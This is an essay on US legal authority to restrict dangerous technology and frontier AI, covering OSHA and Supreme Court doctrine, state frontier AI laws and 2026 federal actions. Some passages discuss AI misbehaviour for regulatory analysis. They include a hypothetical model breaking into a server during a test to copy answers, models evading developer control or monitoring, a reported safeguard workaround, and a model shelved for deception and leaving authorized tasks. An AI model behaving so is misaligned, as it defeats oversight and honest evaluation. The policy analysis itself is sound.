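COVID-19 had killed more than 725,000 Americans by the time OSHA issued its rule in November 2021. The rule required employers with at least 100 employees to make their workers either get vaccinated or test weekly and wear a mask. OSHA estimated in *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) that this would save more than 6,500 workers' lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months.

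That is about 80 times the number of deaths OSHA had claimed to prevent in the asbestos case. The benefit per worker was smaller because the rule covered about 84 million workers. It would have prevented one death for every 13,000 of them, compared with one for every 4,700 asbestos workers. But many of the 84 million were already vaccinated, so the risk to the others was higher than this average suggests.

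OSHA expected the objection that people also catch COVID-19 outside work. It pointed out that it had long regulated noise and blood-borne infections, which people also encounter elsewhere, and that appeals courts had upheld those rules, except for a few applications of the one on blood-borne infections.

In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. Because the case was an emergency request, the justices decided only that the challengers were likely to win. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the unsigned majority opinion held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace safety, not "broad public health measures". The majority considered a vaccination rule for 84 million people a matter of vast economic and political significance, which Congress had to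 authorize clearly. OSHA had not issued a similar rule in its half century of existence.

The majority declined to weigh the 6,500 lives against employers' costs and the number of workers who might quit, saying this was a job for elected officials. It did not find OSHA's evidence inadequate. It also indicated that OSHA could issue narrower rules where the job itself raised the danger, such as for researchers who handle the virus or people in cramped workplaces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022).

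Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented. They thought the rule "perfectly fits" the emergency provision, because the virus was both a new hazard and a physically harmful agent, and they noted that the majority had not disputed that the danger was grave. They added that nothing in the Act limited OSHA to dangers that workers face only on the job. The dissenters had the stronger argument about the literal words. The majority's best answer was that the dissenters' reading would let OSHA regulate almost any danger of ordinary life, because most Americans have jobs.

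On the same day, the Court upheld a different vaccination rule by five votes to four. It covered staff at health care institutions that receive federal money (Somin, 2022, *A Major Question of Power*). Good Morning America reported that it applied to 10.4 million workers in 76,000 facilities. Both rules addressed the same disease, but this one rested on a statute that lets the government attach conditions to its funding, and those conditions had long included infection control. OSHA withdrew its own rule 13 days after the rulings.

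### From the Benzene opinion to *West Virginia*

This demand for clear authority is the major questions doctrine, which Sunstein traces to the Benzene case and Justice Stevens's worry about delegating too much power. In *The Nondelegation Canon's Neglected History and Underestimated Legacy*, Gray finds the same idea in the 2000 tobacco ruling, which he reads as echoing Justice Rehnquist's view that Congress itself should make the critical choices.

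The Supreme Court first used the term "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*. EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan had set carbon dioxide limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without generating less electricity or supporting cleaner sources. The agency expected coal's share of US electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. EPA based the plan on a section of the Clean Air Act that it had used for only four pollutants since 1970, according to the opinion.

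Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, found the power EPA claimed extraordinary, given its history, breadth, and economic and political significance. EPA therefore needed "clear congressional authorization", which required more than a "merely plausible textual basis" (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). The Act told EPA to find the best "system of emission reduction". Roberts conceded that a shift from coal to wind could fit the dictionary meaning of "system", but he did not consider that clear authorization.

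EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public stood throughout but did not affect the outcome. *West Virginia* is a greater obstacle than the Benzene case because an agency that loses for lack of clear authority cannot fix the problem by collecting better data. In the Benzene case, Stevens told OSHA to find a significant risk, and seven years later OSHA did so and adopted the same limit.

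Kagan's dissent called the doctrine a "get-out-of-text-free card". She would have been suspicious only of an agency acting outside its usual field, and she thought limiting power plants' pollution was squarely within EPA's. Lazarus (2024) objects that the doctrine in effect requires Congress to pass a second law confirming the first, which the current Congress cannot do. Justice Neil Gorsuch defended the doctrine as a guard against agencies that exploit gaps in old statutes to take on jobs Congress never gave them. His concern is reasonable, but agencies find it hard to predict when they need a new law because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Major Questions Doctrine and EPA's Regulation of Greenhouse Gas* (2022) notes, the majority gave no clear test for which questions are major.

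The problem extends beyond environmental and safety agencies. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute. Roberts again relied on the doctrine, although some justices who voted with him did not think it applied. Officials who restrict AI models under old trade or security laws could face the same objection.

### *Loper Bright* and *Consumers' Research*

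*Loper Bright* (2024), in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats, ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Court recognized that Congress may still give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. An AI agency would therefore still have some discretion if a statute expressly let it decide which risks are unreasonable.

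In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to revive the constitutional limit on delegation that had worried Stevens. An advocacy group argued that Congress had delegated too much power by letting the Federal Communications Commission collect whatever was "sufficient" from phone companies to subsidize phone and internet service. Six justices rejected that argument. Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, but need not set a numerical cap. An instruction to restrict AI models that pose a significant risk of mass death would very probably pass that test.

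### What a federal AI agency would need

An agency that tried to license AI training under an existing safety law would probably lose for lack of legal authority before a court examined its evidence. In *West Virginia*, Gorsuch suggested that judges consider where a provision sits in its statute, how old it is, what problem it was meant to solve, how the agency has read it in the past, and whether the action matches the agency's expertise. Most of these factors would weigh against relying on 1970s laws on workplaces, chemicals or consumer products. Strong proof that a model could help someone kill a million people would not supply the missing authority. It might even make the case harder, because a danger that large would lead the agency to claim broad powers, and courts look for clear authority when an agency does that.

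Courts are more likely to uphold narrower uses of old laws. OSHA could probably protect an AI laboratory's own staff from a hazard in the building, and FDA can regulate AI that is part of a medical device.

A new AI safety statute should state what finding allows an agency to act. If Congress authorized only "reasonably necessary" rules, a developer could argue that the courts should add a significant-risk requirement, as they did for OSHA. Gray goes further, arguing that courts should never read a regulatory statute to allow substantial rules without evidence of a significant danger. The developer could also argue that Congress had not clearly authorized the most drastic measures, such as stopping a training run. Congress could head off both arguments by specifying the hazards, the finding the agency must make, who bears the burden of proof, and which restrictions follow.

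### When the legislature decides for itself

Neither the Benzene requirement nor the major questions doctrine stops Congress or a state legislature from writing a restriction into law without a finding of risk. In the vaccine case, Gorsuch wrote that the power to respond to the pandemic lay with "the States and Congress".

Courts uphold ordinary economic legislation if a legislator could rationally have thought it would serve a legitimate purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". In 1981, the Court upheld a Minnesota law that banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic jugs but allowed paper cartons. A trial judge had heard the evidence and concluded that the ban would not help the environment, but the Court held that legislators could reasonably have believed otherwise.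 By contrast, FDA had to defend its evidence in court when it banned Monsanto's plastic drink bottles.

The First Amendment sets stricter limits on laws that restrict speech. The legislature must usually show that the problem is real and that the law is reasonably tailored to it. Courts have treated software code as speech in some cases, but whether that protects AI models or their output is unsettled. Courts can also closely review laws that force companies to publish opinions on contested subjects, so requiring disclosure is not always the legally safer choice.

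Even then, judges may accept a prediction of harm. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared that China's government could use the app to obtain data on 170 million American users. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and still deferred to Congress's judgment, although China might not yet have done so.

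Legislatures also may not punish a named company without trial, take property without compensation, or write rules so vague that people cannot tell what they forbid. These limits would affect how a legislature drafted an AI law more than whether it could pass one.

State legislatures face two further constraints. First, they may not discriminate against businesses from other states or impose burdens on interstate commerce that clearly exceed the local benefits. The limit on burdens is fairly weak in practice. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Second, Congress can displace state law. For instance, an OSHA standard overrides a state's workplace standard on the same issue unless OSHA has approved the state's own plan.

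## 2024 to 2026: how state frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release AI models posing an unreasonable risk of disaster. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Both bans would have applied without an agency first finding a risk, but neither took effect. California, New York and Illinois have instead adopted laws that share a definition of catastrophic risk and require developers to study and disclose such risks.

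### Two bans on release

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer could not release such a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed crimes with limited human oversight. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not say how many people make up "mass casualties".

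New York's bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the version that passed. That version barred a large developer from using a frontier model, or making one available to others, when that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through one of the same four types of weapon, or through a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

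Neither bill defined "unreasonable". In federal chemicals law, the same word required EPA to weigh cost until 2016, when Congress told the agency to leave cost out. The two AI bills gave courts no instruction on whether a model's benefits could excuse its dangers. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* overstated the state attorney general's power when it complained that this gave the office "extraordinary discretion". The attorney general could only sue, and a judge would have decided what the word meant. But a company choosing whether to release a model would have had little guidance on which risks were unreasonable.

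SB 1047's bans would have bound developers from the day they took effect. The state would have had to prove an unreasonable risk only when it went to court, where it could seek a fine or an order stopping the release. Because developers hold most of the evidence, the bill would also have required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the attorney general their full safety plans on request.

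New York's ban was narrower than it looked. Harm that a person did with a model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, if the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and if the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A terrorist attack is rarely the probable consequence of releasing software. The New York legislature wrote into its bill much the same limit that Ethyl Corporation had sought without success in 1976, when it argued that EPA had to show that harm from leaded gasoline was probable.

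### The veto and the California report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

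In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He said a California-only law might well be warranted, but it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

His objection to the computing threshold applies less to the ban than to the rest of the bill. The threshold determined which models the bill covered, but the ban then depended on the risk that a particular model posed, which is close to what he wanted. The bill also required developers to write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down before they began training, and those duties depended only on the model's size, not its purpose. He also demanded evidence, but did not indicate how much would be enough for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

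In June 2025 the governor's office published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Legislators drew on the report for their next bill, SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the bill's findings, they credit the group with "sound principles" and describe the aim as a "robust and transparent evidence environment". Companies would disclose more of what they know, employees could report dangers safely, and the state would collect reports of incidents.

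A California Assembly committee analysis warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to limit the harm if capabilities advanced suddenly. Requiring disclosure gives the state better evidence if these fears prove right, and burdens developers less than a ban would if they prove wrong. But it does little to stop a company from releasing a model whose dangers it has honestly disclosed.

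Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized but drops the dollar cost. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it leads to paperwork. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

### How New York lost its ban

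New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole text with one modeled on SB 53. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before she signed the replacement, so its ban may briefly have been in force on paper.

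The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of the ban perhaps the most significant change. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the maximum fines also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators had already removed annual outside audits and protections for employees who report dangers by the time they passed the bill in June 2025, although Cooley attributes those cuts to the later rewrite. Both provisions were in the bill as introduced that March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

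Hochul had a fair point about specificity, at least for the ban. Legislators could have addressed it by defining "unreasonable", as EPA and OSHA have done with numerical benchmarks for cancer risk. Deleting the ban was simpler and brought New York into line with California.

### One definition in three states

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law in July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk, in the same words as the California and New York laws, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

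| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Shared definition in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must come from a single incident | No | No | Yes |
| Excludes public information | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | No | Yes, if available in "substantially similar form" |
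| Legal effect | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Assessment and disclosure |

None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence cases, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. On that reading, a company could not avoid the definition by failing to test its model. "Material" presumably excludes remote or trivial risks, much as the de minimis doctrine does for federal agencies, but the laws give no figure for it.

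"Materially contribute" is a fairly low standard of causation. If a terrorist kills people with a nerve agent made with a model's help, the terrorist is the main cause of the deaths, but the model may still have contributed materially. Unlike the earlier New York text, this standard does not require the developer to expect the attack to be a probable result of releasing the model.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50 victims, so an explosion that badly burned 51 people would meet it even if nobody died. Property can be intangible, so stolen money or destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. New York and Illinois exclude it expressly, and a California Assembly analysis lists the same exclusion for SB 53.

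The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

This list leaves out some serious harms, such as a model teaching someone to build an unusually powerful conventional bomb. It also leaves out a cyberattack in which a skilled human hacker closely directs a model, however much damage follows, because the hacker supplies the oversight. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

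The omission matters because many of the criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyberattacks direct it as a tool. As models do more of the work on their own, more attacks will fall within the definition. It is unclear how a court would treat someone who launches a thousand AI agents and checks the results once a day.

### A size of harm without a probability

The definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one model adds a 1-in-10 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same attack. The first model adds 100 expected deaths a year and the second adds 0.01. The attack is large enough to meet the definition in both cases, so whether the second model's risk counts as catastrophic depends on whether it is "material", and the laws give no way to decide that. OSHA's benchmark of one death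 per 1,000 workers, by contrast, sets a probability but no total number of deaths.

SB 53 leaves developers to decide when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to make that judgment and how it reduces the risk when a model crosses one. New York and Illinois have the same requirement. No official has to approve the thresholds, so one company might set a threshold at the point where a model helps novices complete most steps of a laboratory procedure, and another might wait until the model helps them complete every step.

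The consequences of crossing a threshold are therefore whatever the company has written down. The laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that had promised never to release a model above a certain threshold would break the law if it did. None of the three laws comes closer to a risk-based limit on release. The company can avoid this limit by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In New York or Illinois, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered by this requirement.

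Most of the other duties do not depend on how dangerous a model is. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model at release, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Illinois audit applies to every large developer from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its internal controls, and doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe.

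New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. This is the only outright prohibition in either law, and violators owe $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share.

| | California SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
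|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Specific protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

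The laws also differ in smaller ways. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also lets its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, add reporting and publication requirements by rule. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay until legislators change them.

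Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that legislators in other states, including Michigan, had introduced similar bills. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. That could change if Congress or the courts override the state laws, as the White House wants.

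### Forty deaths

Suppose a novice uses a frontier model's advice to make a toxic gas that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. The harm is too small to be a catastrophe under the definition, and the developer would probably not have to report it. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means that more than 50 people have been killed or seriously injured. A prosecutor could argue that the risk was of a much larger attack and that these deaths partly realized it, but the developer would have a good defense in the casualty threshold.

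However, a developer must report the same 40 deaths if its model escapes its control and causes them, or if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the theft leads to them. Those parts of the definition require only one death or bodily injury.

The definition also covers harm that has not yet happened. After a gas attack that killed 40 people, a developer could hardly claim that a similar attack killing 60 was unforeseeable, so its next risk assessment would have to consider the first attack. Repeated accidents are a worse problem. Twenty unrelated incidents a year that each killed 40 people would kill 800 in total, but none would count as catastrophic.

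New York's original figure of 100 would have excluded more attacks than this one. SB 1047 might have covered an attack that killed 40 people, if a court had counted that as mass casualties.

### Many small thefts

Suppose an AI agent running without supervision steals $2,000 from each of a million people, for a total of $2 billion. Theft is on the list of conduct, and the total is twice the limit. But it is unclear whether the losses arise "from a single incident", because the laws do not define that phrase.

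The state would argue that one model ran one campaign, perhaps with one method over one weekend. The developer would answer that there were a million tiny thefts, each with its own victim and transfer. The state's case seems stronger when the thefts share a cause, such as a flaw in one banking app, and weaker if copies of the model acted independently for different users over a year, even though the public would lose just as much.

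The earlier bills avoided this problem. RAISE as passed counted the total damage from a developer's use or release of a model, with no single-incident limit. SB 1047 expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The limit does have a purpose, since almost any widely used product contributes to $1 billion in losses if enough small frauds are added up over enough years. Counting only losses that occur within a set period or share a common cause would have dealt with that more precisely.

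### Advice that is already online

In the last case, a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen using facts from published papers. The three laws exclude the risk from a model's output if the public can already get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. The exclusion is a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. It applies if the model merely repeats a published protocol.

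The exclusion for publicly available information probably does not apply if the model gathers steps from thirty papers, corrects their mistakes and diagnoses what went wrong in the user's last attempt. Each fact may be public, but the combined advice is not available elsewhere in a similar form. The hard cases are in between, such as a model that rewrites a specialist's article so that a beginner can follow it.

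SB 1047 raised the same difficulty by excluding information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. A LessWrong essay, *my takes on sb 1047*, argued that if a model helps someone through jargon they could not have understood, nobody can assume that it contributed nothing. The question would then be whether the harm would have happened without the model, perhaps because it was easy to hire an expert. The newer laws dropped the "ordinary person" standard, which helps developers because a paper that only specialists can read is still public. However, these laws also require the public information to be in a similar form, which partly offsets that advantage.

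The rule against counting other foundation models as public sources stops a developer from arguing that its model is harmless because a rival's model already gives the same advice. Without this rule, each time a company released a more dangerous model, its competitors could cite that model to excuse more dangerous releases of their own.

### Hacking during a test

Whether an event counts as an incident is least certain when a model does something alarming but nobody gets hurt. Suppose a developer is testing a model's programming skill, and the model breaks into another company's server to copy the answers. Nobody is killed or injured and the loss is small, so only one part of the incident definition could apply. That part covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic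 risk".

The exception for tests would not help this developer, because it applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and the test was about programming. But the break-in might not involve deceiving the developer, especially if the model recorded each step openly in its logs. Even if it did, the developer would be the first to judge whether it showed a materially increased risk of a disaster. Many such episodes would therefore go unreported.

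The earlier bills would have covered more of them. Even when no deception was involved, both required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own initiative "other than at the request of a user", or if important controls failed, provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The narrower rule has some advantages. Models often behave oddly in tests, so requiring companies to report every bad result could overwhelm a regulator with a small staff. It might also lead companies to test less, which would be worse for safety. The exception for tests that deliberately look for deception seems sensible for that reason.

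The case for a broader rule is that close calls are far more common than disasters and provide most of the evidence a regulator can learn from. In its 2017 manure ruling, the D.C. Circuit likewise treated reports as useful even though EPA had never acted on one. A state that later wanted to restrict models for evading control would need evidence that they do so, and the current rules will mostly collect that evidence after somebody is hurt. Injury counts are also a poor measure of the danger when a model evades control in a test, because a more capable model might do the same outside one.

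New York's regulator could require more reporting by rule, without new legislation. In California, the first indication of how much the definition covers will come from the Office of Emergency Services, which must start producing annual summaries of incidents in January 2027. The summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

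## 2026: restrictions on frontier AI without a statutory risk finding

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that lets an agency restrict a frontier model because it is dangerous, but officials and companies held models back anyway. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. In September OpenAI shelved a model after internal tests. None of these decisions required a finding of significant risk like the one OSHA must make before it limits a chemical in workplace air.

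### The executive order

In May, President Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models about three hours before the ceremony. The draft allowed for a 90-day review period before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned that morning to pass on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing.

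On June 2, Trump signed a version with a shorter period, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

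The trigger is a model's skill at cyber tasks, measured by a classified benchmark. The NSA does not have to find that the model is likely to hurt anyone, and the benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

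The order states that it does not authorize licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Because it puts no duty on developers, a company that thought the threshold absurd would have nothing to sue over. Agencies finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the test questions secret but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

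### The June 12 letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much older kind of power. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

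Accounts of the danger differed widely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method supposedly gave users access to the models' full hacking ability, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

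This argument about marginal risk is a fair objection to withdrawing one model while leaving equally capable ones on sale, but the state frontier laws do not let a developer excuse its model's advice by arguing that a rival's gives similar advice.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce did not have to publish a finding or invite comments first, although "unacceptable risk" sounds like the triggers in safety statutes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and that it covered foreign nationals from every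 country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but calls a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce also had to show that it was restricting an export. Its rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fable users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it.

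The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If the answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model looks more like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that Commerce's rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

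Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also raised the possibility that a model's individual answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled goods. That theory might support a narrower order, but the June letter named the models themselves, and the major questions doctrine would make such a broad reading of an export law harder to defend.

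No court ruled on whether the controls were lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion.

A court might have decided what counts as an export, but it probably would not have examined the evidence of danger. The export control statute exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so challengers are mostly limited to claims that the Commerce Department violated that statute or the Constitution. *Judicial review of agency action*, a regulation of the department's export office, also lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private.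 A developer could therefore lose its case without learning what the government thought its model would do.

On June 26 Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic restored global access the next day. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar letter.

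### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release after it previewed the model's capabilities to them. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly called the executive order a de facto preapproval regime by the day GPT-5.6 launched.

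The term "licensing" fits the effect of the restrictions better than their legal form. An ordinary licensing statute specifies who must apply and what they must show, and a rejected company can usually appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. He also concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

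Sacks's reported fear in May came true within weeks, though the pressure came from an export law that the executive order does not mention. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that cancelling the order would make such an episode more likely, because a government with no settled process would improvise under pressure. The government improvised even after Trump signed the order.

### Companies' own triggers

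OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

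OpenAI could act on those results because a company needs no legal ground to withhold its own product. An agency with OSHA's burden of proof would also have had to show how the behavior was likely to injure people. State law gives such decisions a little legal force when a large developer includes its release standard in its published safety framework.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company can meet through either observed or expected acceleration. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

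A trigger that a company can meet based on what it expects to happen resembles the Clean Air Act's endangerment test more than the Benzene test, which is based on existing conditions. Even under an endangerment test, the statement's prediction of faster progress would not be enough, because the agency would still have to explain why faster progress endangers the public.

| Measure in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | Evidence | Court review |
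|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber skill above a classified threshold | NSA director | Classified benchmark | Nothing to challenge, since access is voluntary |
| Export letter to Anthropic | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion, and emerging technology essential to national security | Commerce Secretary | Unpublished | Narrow; one suit ended without a ruling |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | OpenAI, at officials' urging | OpenAI's preview for officials | No order to challenge |
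| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's alignment standards | OpenAI | Internal tests | None |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Observed or expected acceleration | Anthropic | Rate of progress and forecasts | Indirect, if investors sue over a false filing |

### Bills in Congress

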